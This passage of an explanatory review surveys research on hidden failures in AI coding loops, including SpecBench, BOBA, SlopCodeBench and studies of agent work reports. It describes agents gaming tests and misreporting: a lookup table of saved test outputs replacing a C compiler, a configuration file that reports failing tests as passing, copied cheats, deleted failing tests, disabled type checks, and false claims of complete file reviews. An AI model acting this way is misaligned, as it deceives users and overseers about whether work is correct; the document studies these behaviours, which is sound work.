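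The generated tests could also be wrong. In two cases, Claude's first repair was right, but the generated test rejected it and the loop ended with a wrong repair that passed. One of the eight correct late passes had also been right before the loop started. The loop therefore added only five true fixes overall, and 14 of the repairs it accepted were wrong, though the true score still rose slightly.

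### Programs too large to review

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench, released in May 2026, to study loops that write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run any number of times. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests, which average 93 per task, check combinations of those features.

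In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. According to the specification, people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

The measure is the gap between a program's pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 points. The gap differs from the hidden share, which counts accepted programs that are wrong. A large program is almost always wrong somewhere, so the gap measures how far the visible tests overstate how much of it works.

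The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. Nearly all the models reached almost full marks on the visible tests, though weaker models had larger gaps. The gaps also grew with program size. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks had features that were hard to combine.

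### More steps and different searches

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step and found that it never closed. If early versions were merely unfinished, further steps should have closed it. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and clearly grew late in the search. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often grew.

The gap can widen even as the program improves, though. If the visible score rises from 40% to 100% while the held-out score rises from 35% to 70%, the gap widens from 5 points to 30 even though the held-out score doubles. The step-by-step results give only the gap, so they can't show whether the program improved or deteriorated.

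An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, has a similar ambiguity. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each program alone, while the real test was whether it sped up the training of an entire model. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. More search produced more false successes, but part of the rise may have come from agents finding a visible improvement on more of the tasks. That would add false successes even if the same share of visible improvements failed the real test.

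SpecBench also compared three ways of running the loop. Linear, based on Huntley's Ralph, repeatedly revises one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch, based on Karpathy's project, also revises one program but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE grows a tree of versions and extends the one that scores best.

Keeping the top score should favour code that exploits the tests, but the results are mixed:

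| Agent | What changed with the search method |
|---|---|
| Codex | AIDE had the highest held-out score, Autoresearch the largest gap |
| Claude Code | Little: all three methods had gaps of about 43 to 48 points |
| OpenCode | AIDE had the largest gap; the other two had higher held-out scores |

Across agents, the typical gap stayed flattest under Autoresearch, although Autoresearch had the largest gap when used with Codex. Three of the four people who created SpecBench also helped create AIDE, but AIDE doesn't consistently do better on the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model.

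### A lookup table instead of a compiler

In one AIDE run, the search found a partly working program and then discarded it. Codex was asked to write a C compiler and first produced a real one, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later, it used GCC, an established compiler, to get the outputs of the visible test programs and saved them in a 2,900-line table. The replacement identified each test program and produced code that printed the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

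AIDE compares only visible scores, so it selected the lookup table. The table is the special case for "12,50" on a much larger scale, and the true score fell from 43% to zero. The loop would have returned a better program if it had stopped earlier or included a few tests hidden from Codex. The table contains no answers for hidden tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth 9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately exploiting the tests in this case. The program is still a hidden failure, because a developer who trusted the visible tests would believe it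 worked.

The gap can also come from difficulty. On several tasks, it barely changed when the agents could see tests that combined features, which suggests that combining features was hard. The benchmark's name for the measure, "reward hacking gap", is therefore misleading. A large gap shows that the visible tests overstate how well the program works, but it doesn't show that the search caused this or that the agent was gaming the tests.

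### Retesting Claude's C compiler

Zhao and colleagues also tested the compiler Carlini built with a team of Claude agents. Nobody had optimized it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points.

In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs. For instance, it compiled a call that passed three values to a function that takes two, where GCC reports an error. Carlini's agents had worked against the GCC torture suite, more than 900 programs that check whether valid code runs correctly, but not whether a compiler rejects invalid code. Claude's compiler passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features. This is good evidence for the view that weak checks are the problem, because the compiler did well on behavior the suite tested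 thoroughly, and almost all its failures involved behavior the suite didn't test.

However, the gap is probably larger than 14.5 points. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the torture suite, so for this compiler they weren't really held out. If it passed nearly all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the remaining 149, which makes the gap about 30 points. But 61 of those 149 tests check whether the compiler rejects bad code, so the importance of the gap depends heavily on how much someone cares about that.

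Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as the product of "continuous human supervision" and conclude that careful human guidance doesn't prevent a gap. But Carlini writes that the agents worked "without active human intervention" while he concentrated on their tests and environment. The retest is therefore weak evidence about supervision, though it does show what an unattended loop can achieve, and still miss, with unusually strong tests. Chris Lattner, in a review quoted in *The Claude C Compiler*, found similar signs in the code, writing that several design choices "suggest optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions".

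### Falling returns

Many studies find that later attempts solve fewer problems than earlier ones. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on HumanEval, giving each a first attempt and up to five rounds of debugging. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt t as

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the share of problems that the model solves on its first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness fell to 40% of its starting value after two rounds of debugging and 25% after three. Most of the models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

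Most of these models were small or already old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, solved every problem in about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve. The curve fitted poorly for some of the others.

Some decay would occur even if every attempt were as good as the last. In the earlier example with 1,000 easy bugs and 1,000 hard ones, independent attempts close 610 bugs on try 1 but only 164 on try 3. The number falls by 73% because most of the easy bugs have already been closed by try 3, although p and q never change for any bug.

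Harder problems don't seem to be the whole explanation, because starting afresh helped. Adnan and Kuhn erased the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. Llama 3.1 8B then solved 82.3% of the problems instead of 72.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 92.1% instead of 84.1%. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart times, but some gains were very small, and two models solved one fewer problem out of 164 with the earlier restart. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that models get stuck reworking a failed approach, and that a fresh start lets them try others.

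But their experiment can't detect hidden failures, because it used the same tests to end the loop and to judge the result. It also used HumanEval, and Stroebl and colleagues had found that the benchmark's standard tests accept wrong programs. A fresh start that passes more tests might also produce more false positives.

Newer loops also show diminishing returns. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), three models improved over repeated rounds of writing, running and correcting code, but the gains nearly levelled off around rounds six and seven. Gains from independent attempts level off too. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) independently generated up to 8,000 programs for each of five optimization tasks. The final doubling of the sample improved the best score by 0% to 3.6%. Diminishing returns are a good reason to stop making more attempts,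 but they don't show that the accepted code is getting worse.

### When the true score falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways the true score can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the true score rose and then fell when a program kept the best of n answers according to a learned score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found this kind of decline on some datasets but not others.

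The measured score can also rise sharply while the true score stays flat. Wahi describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a model meant to identify defects. One rewrite raised the share of the model's explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Exploits can do more damage when each attempt builds on earlier winners. Oved and colleagues studied evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The winning program scored about five times as high as the best independent attempt, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score.

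In a loop of independent attempts, a winning exploit ends the search, but here it became the starting point for further attempts. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the search's advantage over independent attempts fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. The exploit wasn't inevitable, since with another search method on the same task, the winners of all 40 runs scheduled every transaction. In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks a model can pass only by cheating, allowing repeated submissions raised the cheating rate only modestly, from 33% to 38%.

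When a model judges its own work, its scores can drift away from human judgment as the loop repeats. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human graders then scored every version using the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores rose as well.

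A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. So the inflation seems to have come from the author and judge sharing a conversation, not just from using an AI judge. Both models are obsolete, and an essay has no tests to pass. The closest equivalent for the payments script would be the owner repeatedly asking the model, in the same chat, whether its latest version is correct.

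With recent models and a check that is hard to fool, the true score mostly doesn't fall with more attempts. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, including StarCraft II, Civilization and an unpublished dungeon game. They saved the intermediate versions and later tested more than 5,000 of them in game settings that the agents hadn't seen. In the dungeon game, the latest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25% to 40% of a session, then stayed roughly level. By the last third, nearly every gain came from winning again in a setting that an earlier version had beaten and a later one had lost.

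There were exceptions, in which a later version did worse than an earlier one. One StarCraft II program fell from 12 wins out of 16 to none before finishing with 13. About 12 minutes into its session, GPT-6 Astra had a program that won all 16 games, but its final program won 12. In the dungeon game, however, choosing the best earlier version instead of the last would typically have gained very little.

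These results probably look better than SpecBench's because the agents could play the real game as often as they liked. That check measured almost the same thing as the final evaluation, and a program can't win a game by hiding its mistakes. It can still overfit to the settings the agent practises on. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent chose to end, its last round of testing included no new settings. When Huang and Xiao replaced the practice settings partway through, the final programs' success rate was 12.4 percentage points higher, and it improved in all nine comparisons they completed.

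## Do hidden failures build up over successive changes?

Suppose the owner of the payments script accepts the version that skips the unreadable row, then asks for the average payment. An agent divides 47.50 by the two remaining rows and reports 23.75, when the correct average is 20.00. The new code is correct, and regenerating it wouldn't fix the average, because the fault is in an earlier change that had already passed.

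Most software grows this way, one accepted change at a time, so a hidden failure in one change becomes part of the base for the next. Later code may rely on a wrong result, as in this example, or a silenced error may leave later attempts with less information about what went wrong. The code may also become harder to change, and an agent may copy a shortcut it finds there.

### Twenty requests in a row

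*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request describes a change the project's developers made and is based on the tests they added for it. The agent receives each request in a new conversation and starts from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the results, and it receives the next request even if the tests fail.

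On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 worst, at 39%. If every request must also work at the first submission, and no passing test may later fail, the average falls to 39%.

The drop from 95% to 51% isn't evidence that mistakes build up, because even twenty unrelated tasks, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta find that a constant failure rate of about 3% to 6% per request almost reproduces the stricter result. For Claude Opus 5.5, a constant rate predicts that 56.8% of chains will have no failures, and 55.7% had none in the first set of runs. Evidence of build-up has to come from the requests that follow a mistake.

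### Worse code or missed mistakes

Agents may have trouble later in a chain because their earlier code is hard to extend, even when it works, or because it contains mistakes they didn't notice. Cuadron and Gupta separated these explanations by giving agents the same next request on different versions of the project.

To test the first explanation, they compared the agent's success rate on the next request when it started from the developers' code and when it started from its own. The agent could retry each earlier request until its code passed the hidden tests, so both versions were known to work. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average 1 percentage point lower on the agent's own code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on its own code and 96.5% of the time on the developers'.

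To test the second, they let agents continue from code that contained a mistake nobody had pointed out. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake could not simply be counted again. The next request failed far more often than after a verified success. But mistakes tend to happen in difficult stretches of a project, where the next request may be difficult too. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore also tried the same requests on the developers' code:

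| Model | Next request failed after a verified success | Next request failed after an unnoticed mistake | The same requests failed on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns. In that comparison, the unnoticed mistake does 9 to 19 points of damage, although the figure for Fable 5 is uncertain enough to be compatible with no damage. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests account for roughly a third to a half of the apparent effect.

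The agents hardly struggled to extend their own code when it had been verified, so they don't seem to have been losing the ability to do so. A cluttered context is also unlikely to explain the failures. The agents were continuing one long conversation, but starting a fresh one on the same broken code didn't clearly lower the failure rate for any of the three models that Cuadron and Gupta tried it with. The most likely cause is therefore the mistakes already in the code.

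For each model, the comparison with human code excludes between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects because the agent never produced a verified version to build on. The result therefore applies only to projects the agents could handle. Many of the projects were also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain, so bad structure could do less harm than it would in a large system.

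A further experiment supports the same explanation. After each failed request, the agents received one message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. When a repair succeeded, the next request failed about as rarely as on code that had been right all along. However, the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

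### Why the agents carry on

The agents ran some kind of test before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that has misread a request will often write tests with the same misreading, as happened with the test-driven payments script earlier. Asking another AI system to review the code helped little.

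Chains most often went wrong for the first time when the agent broke a feature that already worked, usually one it had written itself a few requests earlier. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, pieces of Python code that modify functions. It searched the project history for older behaviour it should preserve and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". It concluded that nothing depended on them and redesigned them, which broke two hidden tests from its own earlier request. If those tests had been in the project, the agent could have run them and seen them fail.

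Few of these failures went away by themselves. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, mostly within the next request or two. Later requests then added more mistakes. In the runs that continued from an unnoticed mistake, Fable 5 failed 13% of later requests when one earlier failure was still open, 36% when there were two, and 93% when there were five or more. The last figure overstates the harm caused by the open failures, since chains with five or more were already going badly.

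An AI judge re-ran 1,733 disputed failures and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all 4,787 failed requests, to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. The true failure rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than recorded, though the judge's labels are rough.

In BOBA, the agent can revise its code any number of times before submitting, and it relies on its own judgement, usually supported by its own tests, to check the code. So BOBA also isn't strictly a regenerate-until-it-works loop, but people use agents this way when they hand over one request after another without looking closely. If such a loop leaves a hidden failure in 5% of accepted changes, there is a 64% chance of at least one after 20 changes, and some of the later changes will depend on it.

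### Code that becomes harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents ruin their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and must extend its own earlier program, without seeing a test suite or getting feedback.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. A first version tied closely to Python is correct when the agent submits it, but the agent will have to rewrite much of it later.

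None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage's tests include all those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. Counting only the tests for the current stage, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across models, the share of stages that passed the tests of the main requested features fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Later stages may be harder, and the benchmark doesn't compare verified code with unverified code, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline came from bad structure.

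Orlanski and colleagues measure structure directly with a metric they call erosion. They weight each function by its number of independent paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program with one 100-line function with 12 paths (weight 120) and ten 9-line functions with 3 paths each (total weight 90) has an erosion of 120/210, or 57%. They also measure verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

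Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code had about twice the erosion of 473 open-source Python projects, which got worse less often and by smaller amounts over their histories. Instructions to write clean code lowered the starting levels of erosion and verbosity, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without them.

This conflicts with BOBA less than it seems to. Long-winded, badly organised code can still be a workable base for the next change, at least in a small project and for a model that can read it without difficulty. Poor structure matters for hidden failures if it eventually makes true fixes harder to find, which lowers p for later bugs. *SlopCodeBench* gives some reason to expect that, but BOBA found little sign of it over a few verified requests.

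A program can pass all its ordinary tests and still be insecure. The payments script could print the right total while letting anyone who can edit the payments file run commands on the owner's computer. Two experiments found that security can get worse as a model keeps revising code. One, from 2025, used ten rounds of refinement. The other, from March 2026, followed 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, and security still degraded in 28.6% of chains when the prompts explicitly asked for secure code. Both used older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. But a weak model isn't the only cause, because a loop that never checks security can't reject a revision for making the code less secure.

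### Do agents copy shortcuts?

A hidden failure can also spread by being copied. An agent that reads a codebase to learn its conventions may find a special case that makes a test pass even though the code is wrong, and write another like it.

Hu and colleagues trained models to exploit a weak test program, then tested whether models without this training would copy the exploits. They gave these models passing programs that the trained models had written for other tasks, to use as references. They counted a copy only if the new program used a known exploit, passed the weak test program and failed a strict one. One trained model usually added a configuration file that makes failing tests report as passing. When given ten of its programs as references, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

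How often Opus 4.7 copied an exploit depended on the exploit's form. The other trained model usually made the test program quit early and report success, and Opus 4.7 copied that in only 19% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, while a command to quit has no obvious connection with the task. If so, some of the copying may be closer to following the conventions of the existing code than to deciding to cheat.

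They then removed the trained model and ran a chain of ordinary models, each of which saw only passing programs from the one before. Across all the tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the exploits, but on tasks that a model could solve at most half the time, the exploits often persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro even used the early exit more often as the chain went on, and comments in the code justified it more often and more persuasively.

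Exploits spread more easily when tasks are hard because, as with a single hard bug, fewer of the passing programs are true fixes. Suppose each agent reads k earlier programs, and a small share x of those programs contain an exploit. A fraction of about kx of the agents will see one. If a fraction θ of those agents copy it, kθx of the new programs pass by using the exploit, while a fraction u pass honestly. The exploit's share of passing programs is then about kθx/u, so it grows when kθ is larger than u. With five references and a 10% chance of copying, the exploit dies out if agents solve 90% of tasks honestly and spreads if they solve 30%.

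### The figure of 94%

News coverage in December 2026 reported that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from a different study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to special-case the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which labelled anything that passed the visible tests as accepted.

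Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Adding one sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68 before any teammate had cheated. When Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record, this model's cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. The 4% rate without a bad example therefore does not hold in every setting.

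When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat didn't make it harmless, because the rejected program could still show other agents a method that worked.

The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring for loops like Ralph that start each pass with an empty context window, provided the cheat isn't also in the code.

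### A planted shortcut that nobody copied

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in a more ordinary setting, a small shop program with a failing test. The program adds 15% tax to a price. Two tests match that rate, but a third requires 116 for a price of 100, so an agent can pass all three only by adding a special case or changing the tests. In some versions, the program already contained a similar special case for another price, marked as approved in a comment. Mawer ran Claude Code 200 times, and no run added a special case.

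Several things differed between the studies:

| | Hu and colleagues | Vaid | Mawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut the agent saw | Exploits in programs for other tasks | Usually a teammate's working cheat, often labelled accepted | In some runs, an approved special case for another input |
| Models that could copy it | 14, from several developers | Mostly gpt-5.6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
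| Copying | From almost none to 85% | 94% after an accepted cheat | None |

The choice of model may explain most of the gap. Vaid also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer tested only Claude models from the same generation, so the two results agree where they are most comparable. This behavior isn't a fixed trait of Claude models, since Opus 4.7 often copied the configuration file. It is also not known how gpt-5.6-luna would behave in Mawer's repository.

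Mawer concludes instead that agents learn to cheat from a team's acceptance rules, not from its codebase. The effect of Vaid's single sentence about acceptance supports the claim about rules, but the claim about the codebase is doubtful. In another of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's code, though the record had no labels and no sentence about acceptance, so code alone can be enough to make a model cheat if it is inclined to copy.

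Mawer's other result bears more directly on build-up. In 80 runs, the agent worked on code that contained the old special case, which returns 0.09 for a price of 0.07, where 15% tax gives 0.08. None of the runs removed it. An agent told to fix a different test has good reason to leave an approved line alone, and many programmers would do the same. But this means a shortcut can stay in the code after the loop that accepted it has ended, even when every later agent behaves well.

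## How often assistants hide failures in real projects

Researchers can count hidden failures on a benchmark because held-out tests expose them. Most real projects have no such tests, so researchers have looked for indirect signs instead, such as code that silences errors, removed tests, and agents' reports that don't match what the agents did.

### What hiding looks like in code

Hiding takes a few familiar forms, all of which could occur in the payments script:

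| Form | What the AI system does | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all error handler | Skips any row that causes an error | A total of 47.50 |
| Default value | Counts the unreadable amount as zero | A total of 47.50 |
| Invented data | Fills the gap with the average of the other rows, 23.75 | A total of 71.25 |
| Replaced component | Has the test use a stand-in for the file reader that always returns 12.50 | A passing test, though the script still crashes |
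| Removed test | Deletes the failing test | A clean test run, though the script still crashes |

Programmers call a stand-in like the fake file reader a mock. Mocks are useful when the real component is slow or unreliable, but a test that uses one can pass while the real component is broken.

Catch-all handlers and deleted tests can also have legitimate uses, so searching a project for them doesn't give a count of hidden failures. Someone has to know what the program was supposed to do to tell which ones hide a failure.

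DAPLab, a Columbia research group, published a list of nine common failure patterns in January 2026. Its researchers had built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, recorded every failure, and sorted the hundreds they collected. Two of their examples come from a journal app with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. In one, the agent had put a placeholder where the access key for an outside service belonged, so the call failed and the app displayed "Today was a good day…" instead of a summary. In the other, the code caught an error but recorded it only in the developer console, which most users never open, so the screen stayed on "Generating…".

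The stock sentence about a good day is clearly a hidden failure, because it looks like a working feature. The stuck screen is only partly hidden, since the user can see that something is wrong but not what. The researchers attribute these failures to agents adding just enough error handling for an app to run from start to finish.

The list doesn't give rates, and some of its patterns are easy to see, such as a calendar that shows the days in a single column. The researchers also chose the applications themselves and tested the tools in November 2025. Their work is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would run into these problems.

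### A confident repair in the wrong place

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, describes one such repair. A developer was running Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied from one project into another, when it crashed. The developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a detailed bug report and an extensive rewrite. The tool no longer crashed, but its output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

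Two files in the developer's project caused the problem because their names differed only in capitalisation, and a Mac by default treats such names as the same. Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, reported an error, and Vendetect displayed it along with a long technical trace. Deep recursion can crash a Python program, but the function was not at fault because it only ever called itself a few times. The tool's author found the cause after some minutes of debugging and changed Vendetect to explain the problem more clearly.

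Claude's rewrite passed if the check was only whether the crash had stopped, but it immediately failed the existing unit tests. The case therefore supports blaming weak checks at least as much as it supports blaming the model. It also shows that reading the model's explanation is a limited check, because Claude's account of the bug had seemed plausible even to the person who wrote the function. But the author chose the story to illustrate an argument about what language models can't do, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

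### An impossible request

Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs described a small experiment in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss gave several models a short program that used a column missing from its data table, and asked them to fix the error. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so the helpful answers were to point out that the column didn't exist or to add a check that would reveal that it was missing.

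In AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026), GPT-4 handled the request well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, but GPT-5 produced a plausible but wrong solution every time. The equivalent for the payments script would be a model that adds up the invoice numbers when the file contains no amounts.

Twiss's experiment sets p to zero in the probability model, so any code that ran and printed a result was a hidden failure. This makes it a clean test of whether a model will report that it can't do what the user asked, but an unrepresentative one, because most errors can be repaired. Twiss asked for code without an explanation, which ruled out the most natural honest reply, although a model could still have written code that stopped with a clear message.

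Twiss thinks newer models learned this from users, because developers trained them on whether people accepted the code. That would be the training effect described earlier, but the experiment can't identify the cause because it only compared finished models on one prompt. Ten trials of that prompt are also too few to show that coding assistants in general got worse, and all three models are now well behind the best ones.

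### Reports that overstate the work

People who use agents often read the agent's summary instead of the code, so a false summary can hide a failure that the code would reveal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) looked for such summaries in about 8,600 real sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The rest came from staff at Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study.

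The Transluce team started from Greenblatt's idea of apparent-success-seeking and measured two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the session's evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check or review without the user's permission, for example by deleting a failing test or switching off an automatic check.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session by a written procedure, which *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints in full. To look for overselling, it collected the agent's claims about the finished work, such as "all tests pass", and then searched the session for evidence behind each one. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent reported a check it never ran. It didn't count if the agent disclosed the gap in the same message.

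The judge also marked a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result. Honest mistakes and cases with unclear evidence didn't qualify. While refining the procedure, the team had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue the agent's side in every case flagged as severe and decide whether to overturn the verdict. The team then reviewed the disagreements by hand.

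| | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one of the sessions with overselling, the agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. One test was failing, so the agent removed it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the removal and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick, in its summary. In another session, an agent considered fixing the type errors in some test files, then added a line to the top of each file that turned off type checking.

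The 1.8% is not an estimate of how often agents leave hidden failures, because an agent can leave one without overselling its work, or oversell its work without leaving one. If an agent skips the unreadable row and openly says so, it has left a hidden failure but hasn't oversold anything. An agent can also claim to have run tests that it never ran and still have written correct code. The team usually couldn't see the full codebase, so it often couldn't tell how much a deleted test mattered.

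The figure is probably also too low as a measure of misleading reports. It leaves out every case that wasn't severe, and the team designed the procedure mainly to avoid false alarms. Omissions were especially hard to catch, because finding one means checking the whole session to confirm that something is missing.

The rates in the two columns differ so much that it would be risky to apply either one elsewhere. The two groups of sessions involved different people, tasks and models. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. Many other sessions required no review, so the agents had none to evade.

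Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also used SWE-chat, but started from conversations in which the agent later admitted that a report was false. Overstated success was the most common kind of false report, and others included misreported observations and faulty technical explanations. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded response and running time. These figures cover only false reports that someone noticed, and a report that nobody questioned would have led to no extra messages.

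### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) measures misleading reports more exactly, but on artificial tasks. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review, some with planted defects, and compares the agent's final report with the record of which files it opened. If the agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the claim is false, so there is no need to guess the agent's intent.

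Twelve agents took part, eight of them proprietary and running in their makers' own software. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't say the review was incomplete. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

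OverclaimBench's 55% and Transluce's 1.8% are compatible. OverclaimBench counted any undisclosed gap, however harmless, on tasks where skipping files is tempting. Transluce counted only severe cases, across whatever work people were doing, and a small bug fix gives an agent less opportunity to skip anything.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, their own November summary, that skipping files had real consequences. In a loop, it makes an agent's review of its own work a weaker check than it appears. Suppose the payments script were one of 40 files and, before accepting a change, the owner asked the agent to review them all. The agent might report no problems after reviewing only 25.

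### What happens to the tests

Another source of evidence is pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. On public projects, they leave a record of any change to the tests.

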